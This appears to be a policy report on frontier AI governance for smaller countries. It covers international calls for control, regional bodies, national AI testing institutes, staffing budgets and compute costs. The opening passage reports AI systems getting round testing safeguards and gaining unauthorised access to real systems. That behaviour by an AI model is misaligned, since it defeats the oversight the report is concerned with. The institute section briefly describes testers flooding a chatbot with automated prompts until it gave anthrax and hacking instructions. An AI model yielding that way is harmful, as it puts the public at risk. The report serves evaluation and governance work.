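Small states have a better chance of success when many governments make the same demand in the same words. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories cited recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems.

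They wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and "sufficient access" for qualified independent evaluators. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when a model's capabilities crossed an agreed threshold.

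The launch list names leaders or ministers from 20 countries, as well as the president of the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

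The World Bank has for years classed five of the 20 (Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye) as middle-income countries. The list included no low-income countries and none from Latin America or the Caribbean. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. Stubb and Støre met virtually with leaders from 29 countries on 28 October, and 32 states and the Commission had signed by the Bridgetown summit.

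The signatories addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the two governments with power over nearly all the leading developers did not sign. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, points to Finland's withdrawal from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines. It has since left, with Stubb citing Russia, which never joined, and its army now plans to buy a million new ones. Zaghloul expects limits on AI to be just as fragile while the main powers stay outside.

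The comparison is an argument against a treaty in which members give up something that a rival keeps. The argument is weaker for Kenya, which has no frontier model to give up. Kenya stands to gain from the request for evaluation in every region, which other signatories could start to meet without the United States or China. The proposed institution is still only an idea to explore, with no membership or voting rules, so this is a good time for the five to say what they want from it.

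France instead brought in the companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text of the Paris Call, which leaders and chief executives signed on 9 November. It lists nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the only developing country among them. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

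| | Finnish–Norwegian Call | Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Mandatory before release | A common framework for evaluation and risk management, with no explicit duty to test before release |
| Outside evaluators | Sufficient access to assess risks | Developers' support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| International body | Explore creating one | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help |
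| Harm across borders | No provision | Laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Shutting a model down | A general principle of human control | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms for models within their control |
| Companies | None signed | Nine on the Dutch list |

Britain, France and Japan did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian text at its launch, but they did sign the softer Paris Call. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and it does lack shared limits on risk. Even so, it supports both of Mottley's demands better than the Finnish–Norwegian text does. The companies promised only that they would be able to stop their own models, so a buyer that wants the right to order a stop still has to ask for it. Barbados could reasonably ask any of these companies for that right.

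In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron proposed that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. allAfrica reported that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call by then. Mottley's condition applies to one purchase, but Macron's would apply to every company that wanted to sell in a country, so it could protect people who never deal with a government system. However, a company could meet the condition without changing anything, by signing a text full of phrases like "where appropriate". And if Google and Meta kept refusing to sign, a government would have to shut out their models, which Barbados could not do, though the European Union might be able to.

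The two ideas would work better together. A group of importing countries could ask for something they can check, such as test results in the main languages of each market, starting with public contracts. If the EU later took up Macron's condition, these countries could ask it to include the same clause, preferably before it finished its draft.

### What regional texts can do

Neighbouring governments can agree on a list of demands before a company or a foreign power presents its own. The African Union, which has 55 members, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. According to Okolo and Raji, its drafters sorted the risks into four groups. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres' use of water. System-level risks include bias and misuse of personal data, and structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. The fourth group, risks to African values,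 covers misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Critics had said that many of these risks were overlooked at Bletchley.

The strategy is not binding, but governments have used it. By April 2025, 22 member states had begun drafting national strategies in line with it, with technical help from the African Union, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Aligned strategies give these governments some bargaining power, because a company finds it harder to play them off against each other when they ask for the same thing. However, the African Union cannot fine a company or close a market, so each government still has to act under its own law.

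The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide in February 2024, aimed largely at organisations that design and use AI. The guide is easier to apply than a statement of values, but ASEAN's members have since backed different initiatives. Singapore signed the Finnish–Norwegian Call, while seven of the 11 members have joined a new Chinese-led organisation. BRICS is a broader and looser group. Its leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that put the UN at the centre of global AI governance. The statement is useful for developing countries to cite, but BRICS is unlikely to agree on demands for Chinese developers because China is a member.

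### China's organisation and America's exports

China has gone further than any of these groups by founding a permanent institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards.

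SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, gives the full list of members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Asterisks mark the eight that joined later.

| Region | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Asia, with Russia | Brunei*, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran*, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam* |
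| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan*, Tanzania*, Togo*, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica*, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia*, Serbia |

Under the agreement, any state may join the organisation. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit observers. The organisation's first priority is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI.

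Neither SESEC nor the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the Council's voting rule, so a ministry should check the agreement before its country joins. One vote per member would favour the many small states. A consensus requirement would let any member, including Lesotho or China, block a decision. If votes were weighted by financial contributions, China would probably control the outcome. Whatever the rule, China hosts the headquarters and has the strongest AI companies in the membership. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

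The United States offers partner countries equipment but no council to join. In New Delhi it presented exports of chips, cloud services and models. Brookings also describes a National Champions Initiative, which would include a partner country's leading AI firms in the American package. A Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the government's overseas volunteer programme, would help with installation. The export programme is also meant to let buyers keep sensitive data inside their borders. For a ministry that needs a working system next year, this may be worth more than a council seat in Shanghai. But the ministry's influence would end with the contract, and it would have no say in how the supplier tests the next model.

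So far, governments have not had to choose between the Chinese organisation and the Finnish–Norwegian Call. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan became founding members of the organisation in July and signed the Call in September.

### Rival blocs, copied laws and single suppliers

It is too early to call the Chinese organisation a rival bloc, as Mills does, given those three countries and its stated aim of supporting the UN, whose Secretary-General attended the signing. But none of the nine countries on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories belongs to it, and the danger of a split would grow if the two sides began to attach conditions. If European markets required one set of tests and Chinese suppliers followed another, Kenya might have to pay for both or give up one group of suppliers. Even without a split, every new organisation adds meetings for the same two officials.

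Another problem with copying a foreign law is that companies quickly learn to ignore the copy if nobody can enforce it. Okolo and Raji point out that a Nigerian bill provides for risk assessment but, unlike the EU law, does not sort AI systems by level of risk, and it lacks the technical detail that developers would need to comply. A Kenyan bill of 2023 would require licences for AI and robotics, but its critics found no effective means of enforcement. Country B would do better with one short rule that it can enforce, such as a duty on large chatbot providers to answer the electoral commission within a day during a campaign.

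Dependence on one supplier can undo the gains from coalitions and bargaining. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara had paid for the services, and India had not imposed the sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A small country could similarly lose access to the AI model that runs its clinics, so a contract like the one for Barbados should also require the supplier to give notice before it cuts off the buyer.

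Brookings considers it unrealistic for most countries to build the whole chain from chips to models, and recommends "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list what it depends on, decide which gaps it can afford to close, spread its purchases among suppliers, and use standards and contracts to make their systems work together. India has focused on public digital services that work across 22 languages rather than making everything itself. A smaller country might run an American model for one service and a Chinese open-weight model for another, with each ready to replace the other. That costs more than buying from one company and requires staff who can tell whether the replacement is safe to use.

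## Setting up a body that can test AI models

Few governments employ anyone who can tell whether one AI model is a safe replacement for another. Britain founded its AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit to do this kind of work, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, although some barely exist yet. Most developing countries have none, so they rely on what developers and foreign institutes choose to publish.

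### What an institute does

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the British institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers report such faults to the company, which tries to fix them. Other staff measure what models can do, for instance by setting them a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

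The institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. Its staff in London are unlikely to check whether a chatbot gives the right polling date in Country B's main language. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Without testers of its own, Country B can't tell whether a published result applies to the version of a model its hospitals use, or whether a supplier has fixed a fault.

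An institute reduces this dependence but doesn't end it. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Britain got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If Britain can lose access, Country B would be unwise to build an institute whose main job is testing unreleased models. The institute would have plenty of work testing models already on sale in the country.

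### Four ways to build one

The costs, staff numbers and times below are rough estimates for a small middle-income country.

| Form | Yearly cost | Staff | Legal powers | Time to first results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National institute | $3–10 million | 20–50 | Whatever its founding law grants, which may be nothing | 1–2 years |
| Unit in a regulator or university | $0.5–2 million | 5–15 | The regulator's existing powers; none in a university | 6–12 months |
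| Network of universities or public laboratories | $0.5–3 million | 10–30, many part-time | Usually none of its own | About a year, if one partner is in charge |
| Regional body | $3–10 million, shared | 20–50 | Only what member states hand over | 2–6 years |

Britain's institute is one of the more expensive in the first group. By May 2026 it had £360 million of government money and about 100 staff, and HM Treasury added £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. The British institute works quickly, and published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. It also has direct access to the prime minister, whom its chief technology officer advises. But it cannot make a company hand over a model,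 and companies don't tell its researchers how they trained their models.

In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million for wider research on trust in technology. In 2026, the institute published advice on testing a whole AI system, such as a hospital's booking assistant, rather than only the model inside it.

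If a government wants its testing body to have legal power, a regulator is the better place for it. Italy's data protection authority could act against ChatGPT under a law it already enforced, which the far richer British institute could not have done. Brazil's Senate took a similar approach in December 2024, when it passed a bill that would have the data protection authority coordinate AI oversight. The bill then went to the lower house. The main drawback is that companies may be less open with a body that can fine them. The regulator's head may also move the testers to other work when the office is busy.

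France and India both divided the work among existing organisations. According to Indiplomacy, France announced its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, with the government's defence and security secretariat in charge. Its members include the cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute and LNE, the national testing laboratory. These bodies already had staff, equipment and budgets. By July 2026, INESIA was publishing guidance for other evaluators.

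India announced its institute in the same month, with a central office and university partners. The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme responsible for it, originally set aside about 20 crore rupees ($2.4 million) for safety over five years, out of more than 10,300 crore. In October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). India has therefore been funding safety research before formally setting up the institute. Its legal powers are also unsettled. The IT minister had promised a consultation paper by early November, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was still not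 out.

A regional body makes sense where no single country can afford a good team. The European Union has the strongest one, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. The EU can do this because its members have given it lawmaking powers and companies don't want to lose access to its market. The African Union has weaker lawmaking powers, and companies would lose less by leaving its market.

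In 2025, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposed an African AI Safety Institute, but there is no sign that the African Union has founded it. Setting up a body by treaty could take a long time. African governments adopted a treaty for a continental medicines agency in February 2019, and the agency got its first director-general only in 2025. Caribbean governments set up their regional public health agency faster, by merging five existing health bodies. It began work in 2013, 18 months after they signed the agreement to create it. A Caribbean AI testing unit could likewise start inside an existing organisation, perhaps the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, and seek its own treaty only after it had produced results.

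Country B should start with a testing unit in a regulator and a written agreement with a university. This arrangement is cheap and gives the testers some legal power. The government could later turn the unit into a national institute or merge it with a neighbouring country's.

### The international network and who belongs to it

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries were Britain, France, the United States, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

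The network's purpose narrowed when its name changed. In 2024 the members listed inclusion as one of four areas of work, alongside research, testing and guidance. They now describe their task as the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Poorer countries still benefit from good measurements, but the narrower purpose gives the members less reason to recruit. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), said its centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good science.

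The network had the same members in July 2026 as at its founding. Kenya is still the only developing country among them, and none is from Latin America or the Caribbean. India is not a member, even though the members planned to hold discussions at its summit in February 2026.

The network has no published entry procedure. Founding members evidently did not need a finished institute, because France announced INESIA two months after the launch and Australia opened its centre in 2026. Kenya had no dedicated institute either, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found none in Africa in 2025. But the founders could set their own terms, and a newcomer presumably has to persuade the ten members. Country B's best approach is to write to Britain as coordinator, attach a test it has completed, and ask to observe a joint exercise before it asks for membership.

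Members mostly share methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their first joint guide, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July. The guide explains how to choose a test that fits its purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and keep records that help find errors. Non-members can read the guide and use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use.

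Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but said evaluators should withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with details of how they defeated a model's safeguards. Non-members therefore can't expect to receive the most sensitive material, and many members may not receive it either.

Non-members mainly miss the chance to help write the guidance and design the joint tests. Kenya, a member, took part in a 2025 test that included Swahili. Non-members also lack the working contacts that let a tester with a strange result call someone who has seen it before. Membership doesn't bring access to unreleased models, however. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, so Kenya did not receive it despite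 its membership.

Countries outside the network can also work with each other. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* with a Cambridge researcher, and the contributors included two people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Ethiopia has joined the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership*, 2026). However, membership cannot replace the network's guidance until the organisation produces its own.

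### A first year for a team of ten

Suppose Country B puts ten people in its communications regulator. Salaries vary widely between countries, so the figures below, in US dollars, are only illustrative.

| Item | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- |
| Director | $80,000 |
| 2 senior evaluators at $70,000 | $140,000 |
| 3 engineers at $45,000 | $135,000 |
| 2 language and subject specialists at $35,000 | $70,000 |
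| Lawyer, who also handles incident reports | $40,000 |
| Administrator | $25,000 |
| Pensions and other employer costs, at 20% of pay | $98,000 |
| Use of models and rented computing power | $120,000 |
| Part-time testers and markers | $60,000 |
| Office, laptops and secure storage | $80,000 |
| Travel and training | $50,000 |
| Audit and outside legal advice | $30,000 |
| Reserve | $72,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,000,000** |

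This is about a tenth of the American centre's 2026 budget and roughly twice what India's original safety allocation comes to per year.

The director should spend the first three months agreeing with ministries on which decisions the tests will inform and what results would change them. INESIA gives this advice to evaluators with few resources, and recommends a quick, light test before a thorough one. In Country B, the health ministry might need to decide whether to renew a chatbot contract, and the electoral commission whether to demand a correction before a vote. If the decision would be the same whatever the result, the team should test something else.

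By the sixth month, the engineers should have Inspect running and have repeated another group's published test on the same model version. If their score is very different, they have probably made a mistake, and it's much better to find it before accusing a company of anything.

The team can then run its first original test, perhaps by asking the chatbots that people in Country B use most a few hundred questions about voting. It should send the wrong answers to the companies, give them 30 days to respond, and test again. In the last quarter it should publish the results with their limitations. It should also rehearse deciding how to respond to an incident, such as a hospital ringing on a Saturday to say that its AI system has been recommending the wrong doses.

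Ten people should leave a lot of work to others:

- Institutes with security clearance should test for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and run the hardest cyber tests.
- Universities can recruit speakers of local languages and look after the recordings and texts.
- The national computer emergency team, if there is one, should deal with attacks in progress.
- Larger institutes can maintain the testing software and study how models work internally.

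The team should choose the questions and make the final judgement itself. It also needs one named officer who can receive confidential warnings about dangers the team doesn't test for, since a foreign institute that finds something serious will otherwise have nobody to contact.

### How institutes fail

Some institutes exist mainly in announcements, which can be hard to see from abroad. In May 2026, The New York Times listed India among the countries that had formed an institute, but five months later Shrivastava spoke of its formal constitution as still to come. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that the country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark"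 (a standard set of test questions). Anyone judging a new institute should ask for the director's name, this year's budget and one published test. If it has none of these after 18 months, the government would do better to give the money to a university that is already testing models.

Losing staff to industry is a more common danger, and money alone won't prevent it. Most offers at the British institute range from £65,000 to £145,000, according to Jobs Radar, which reposts the institute's job adverts, yet many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. A senior evaluator in Country B would earn just over a third of that £145,000 maximum. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and note that organisations in developing countries struggle to match the pay and equipment offered elsewhere.

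Country B should therefore plan for people to leave. Two people should know how to run each test, and they should document it well enough for a third to repeat it. Joint posts with a university would let evaluators publish and teach, which some will value more than a modest pay rise. A contract could also bar them for, say, six months from joining a company whose model they had tested. A longer ban might put off good applicants.

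Capture by a supplier is harder to spot, because it can begin with a generous offer. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, so the credits are less troubling than they would be at a body that judges those companies' models. If a developer gave Country B's testers free credits, the testers would find it awkward to publish a damning report on its model just before the credits came up for renewal. They should pay for the most important tests from their own budget, disclose every gift publicly, and avoid relying on a single company's model to grade test answers.

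The body also needs rules on its staff's personal interests. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Matt Clifford, who had defended Bletchley's short guest list, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked the minister what checks the government had made. A small country has fewer experts to choose from, so it may have to accept some with ties to industry. It can still require them to declare their interests publicly and bar them from testing their own company's models.

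Donors can steer an institute without meaning to. If a foreign foundation pays for research on biological weapons and nobody pays for election tests, Country B's team will soon become expert in biological weapons but not in elections. The government should pay the director and senior evaluators itself, which comes to about $264,000 a year in this budget, including employer costs. Donors can pay for equipment, training and extra projects. If a donor withdrew, the team would shrink, but the people who choose the research questions would keep their jobs.

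## Working out how much compute is needed and getting it

Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, needed to train, run or test AI models. The first-year budget for Country B's ten testers includes $120,000 for using models and renting compute. That is a tiny sum for a frontier developer, but the testers have a much smaller job.

### How unequal compute is

The best-known count of where AI chips can be rented comes from Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford. They used the customer websites of nine large cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, to find where each rented out AI chips at the end of 2024. They found such chips in only 32 countries, about one in six. American companies ran 87 of the 132 computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Africa and South America had very few of these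 hubs.

This method counts places, so a small hub in São Paulo counts as much as a huge one in Virginia. It leaves out chips that belong to governments, universities and smaller providers, and those that AI companies keep for themselves. It also doesn't show who can use the chips. A researcher in a country with no hub can rent chips in Frankfurt, while one who lives near a hub may find that foreign customers have booked all its chips.

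The UN panel's July 2026 report used a measure closer to the amount of compute. According to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), 75% of the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of chips linked to work as one machine) were in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gives the same percentages, also for 500 machines, but as shares of total computing performance rather than of the number of machines. The panel probably meant shares of performance too. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, because many owners don't disclose what they have. The figures are good evidence of the American lead but provide almost no information about a small country with a few dozen chips.

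The gap in use is much narrower. In *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, Boechat (2026) reports that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, against 16.2% in the Global South. People can use a chatbot, and be harmed by it, even if their country has no AI chips. Many people are still cut off altogether. Okolo and Raji cite a figure showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access.

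### Testing, adapting and training

Testing a model through its public interface takes very little equipment. The testers send questions over the internet, the developer's computers run the model, and the developer charges for each answer. Country B's team could ask every popular chatbot about polling dates with a laptop, a decent connection and a way to pay, as long as the developers' terms allow the test.

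Running an open-weight model takes chips with enough memory to hold its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each needs 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good gaming card. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes. Eight data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each would hold it, with a little room left for the text it is processing.

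At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, those eight chips cost $24 an hour, or $2,400 for a 100-hour test. In return, the team can check the exact version a hospital plans to install, keep patients' records on machines it controls, and repeat the test two years later on an unchanged model. Adapting a model to a local language usually takes more memory than running it, but some methods reduce the amount needed. Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed in *QLoRA* (2023) that a single 48-gigabyte chip could adapt a model with 65 billion weights. They compressed the original weights, left them fixed and trained a small set of extra ones.

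Training a frontier model costs far more. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that the most expensive training runs will reach $1 billion by 2027, a thousand times the annual cost of Country B's whole testing team.

Useful safety work rarely needs a training run of that size. A team can use a model's public interface to check whether it gives false voting dates, and can rent chips to test how easily someone could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Some research does require training, such as studying which training data makes a model more dangerous. Universities can do much of this with small models, although the results may not hold for large ones. A government may still want to train its own large model for economic reasons or to depend less on foreign suppliers, but it shouldn't wait for one before it starts testing.

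### What a test costs

Suppose the team writes 1,000 questions in each of 10 languages and asks 5 models each question 3 times, because models don't always give the same answer. That makes 150,000 calls. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. At 1,000 tokens a call and $10 per million tokens, the test costs $1,500.

People cost far more. The table adds their work and a test of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as filling in a benefits claim on a website. In the agent test, the same 5 models each attempt 100 tasks in one language, 3 times per task. The wages and times are illustrative.

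| Item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model use for the questions | 150 million tokens at $10 per million | $1,500 |
| Translation and checking | 9,000 translated questions at $2 | $18,000 |
| Human grading | 150,000 answers at 2 minutes each, $5 an hour | $25,000 |
| Model use for the agents | 1,500 runs of 2 million tokens at $10 per million | $30,000 |
| Engineers' review of agent runs | 300 runs at an hour each, $25 an hour | $7,500 |
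| **Total** | | **$82,000** |

People account for 97% of the cost for the questions, while model use accounts for 80% of the cost for the agents. Country B can afford one full round, but a second would use up the $60,000 for part-time testers and markers long before the $120,000 for models and compute.

Actual pricing is more complicated than a flat $10. At the end of 2025, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. If each question took 200 tokens and each answer 800, testing five models at those prices would cost $3,150. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and developers usually charge for that reasoning as output. Another 5,000 tokens of reasoning per call would add $18,750. The team could set a lower limit on reasoning, but then it might no longer be testing the models as the public uses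 them.

Running agents can cost less than the figures in the table, because agents reread the same text at every step and several developers discount repeated input by around 90%. If 1.8 million of the 2 million tokens were repeated and the rest were split equally between new input and output, a run at the Opus prices would cost about $4 instead of $20. Prices change several times a year, so the team should redo this calculation with current prices and try five runs before it commits to 1,500.

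Language also affects the bill. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The gap is smaller in newer models, but the team should still measure it on a few translated questions.

The easiest way to save money is to grade only a sample of the answers. For each model and language, the team could mark one answer to each of 300 questions. That would be 15,000 answers in total and cost $2,500. If a model got about half of its answers in a language wrong, the margin of error would be roughly 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for all 1,000 questions. A sample this size is enough to show that a chatbot gives wrong polling dates far more often in one language than in another, but not enough to rank two chatbots 3 points apart.

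### The UN panel's brief on capacity-building

In November 2026, just before the Bridgetown summit, the UN Scientific Panel published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. Its main finding was that developing frontier models is not the only route. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said countries can take three routes: using existing AI systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building their own models. It thought the choice should depend on the problem, available resources and national priorities. Every route also requires data, suitable compute, skills, institutions and ways of working that make use of the technology.

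The panel drew its evidence from several regions and noted that the effect of frontier models on whole economies remains uncertain. Narrower systems have a better record in some fields. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on its website, mentions documented benefits from task-specific applications in health and agriculture. It also mentions national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources.

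The panel warned that access alone doesn't ensure that a country benefits. Models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can get round the safeguards more easily in some of these languages. Boechat adds that the panel advised testing models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. Rich governments often skip such checks too. The panel cited OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

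For a country that wants a say in AI safety, the UN panel's most useful advice is about testing. 卢 (2026) reported in *联合国小组：开发前沿模型并非获得AI能力唯一路径* that the panel called the ability to evaluate AI systems the cheapest strategy and the one with the most leverage. It wanted local communities to hold their own sets of test questions, which can reveal faults that international suppliers have missed. A government can then use the results to negotiate with a supplier, adapt the system or reject it. The panel expected evaluation tools to be worth several times more if neighbouring countries share them.

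The worked budget supports the claim about cost, since the ten-language question test comes to $44,500, about 15% of what a new eight-chip server might cost. Sharing questions would work better for some subjects than others. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could all use the same Swahili questions about malaria drugs, but each would need its own questions about polling stations.

The panel also argued that data, and the rules for managing it, can be reused more than anything else a country pays for, yet attract the least investment. India's budget fits this. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, set aside about 4,563 crore rupees (roughly $500 million) for compute, 23 times the 200 crore for a dataset platform. Chips are outdated in perhaps five years, while a well-made collection of recorded speech can help to adapt one model this year and test another in 2035. The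 collection needs upkeep, however, because facts change and a test loses value once its answers are in the training data.

The panel is less convincing on risk. According to Xinhua, it thinks countries can "sidestep many AI risks" if they build narrower systems, develop models in their own languages and keep guardrails on frontier models. A country can avoid some risks by keeping frontier models out of its hospitals, but it is still exposed to what others do with them, as Country B found before its election.

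Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* warns that the UN's plans, which favour private investment and the spread of AI into new markets, could deepen reliance on infrastructure from the Global North. This objection is fair for a programme that consists mainly of cloud subscriptions, but it is weaker against the panel's advice on data and testing, because Country B could keep its test questions and use them on any supplier's model.

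### Ways to get compute

Most testers can already rent compute. The other options depend on a government or donor, and large announcements are a poor guide to how much compute testers will get.

| Option | Money pledged | Delivered so far | Who controls access | What tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting | None | Immediate, if the user can pay | The cloud company | Foreign exchange; closed accounts |
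| India's subsidy | About $500 million for compute over five years | More than 38,000 chips on offer; spending behind budget | The Indian government | Competition from firms that train models |
| Regional chip pools | No sum at Bridgetown | No pool from the Bridgetown proposal yet | Undecided | Power supply; disputes over sharing |
| Donated credits | Varies by donor | Only what testers use before the credits expire | The donor | Expiry; conflicts of interest |
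| Global fund | A target of $1–3 billion | No sign of any payment | A steering committee that includes donors | Voluntary contributions |

A team that rents pays only for the hours it uses. An eight-chip server might cost $300,000 to buy and another $50,000 a year for power, repairs and part of an engineer's time, for a total of $500,000 over four years. At $24 an hour, $500,000 would rent equivalent chips for about 20,800 hours, so buying would be cheaper only if the server were busy more than nearly 60% of the time, day and night. Ten testers won't use it that much. Even much larger buyers have trouble with idle chips. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused.

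Paying for compute can be harder than finding the money. Cloud companies and developers usually charge in dollars, and in 2022 several Nigerian banks limited customers to $20 a month of foreign spending on their naira cards. Under that limit, the $1,500 of model use in the worked example would have taken more than six years to pay for. A finance ministry can solve this by giving the testing team a small dollar account. The team should also have a second supplier, because a company can suspend an account if a safety test looks like an attack.

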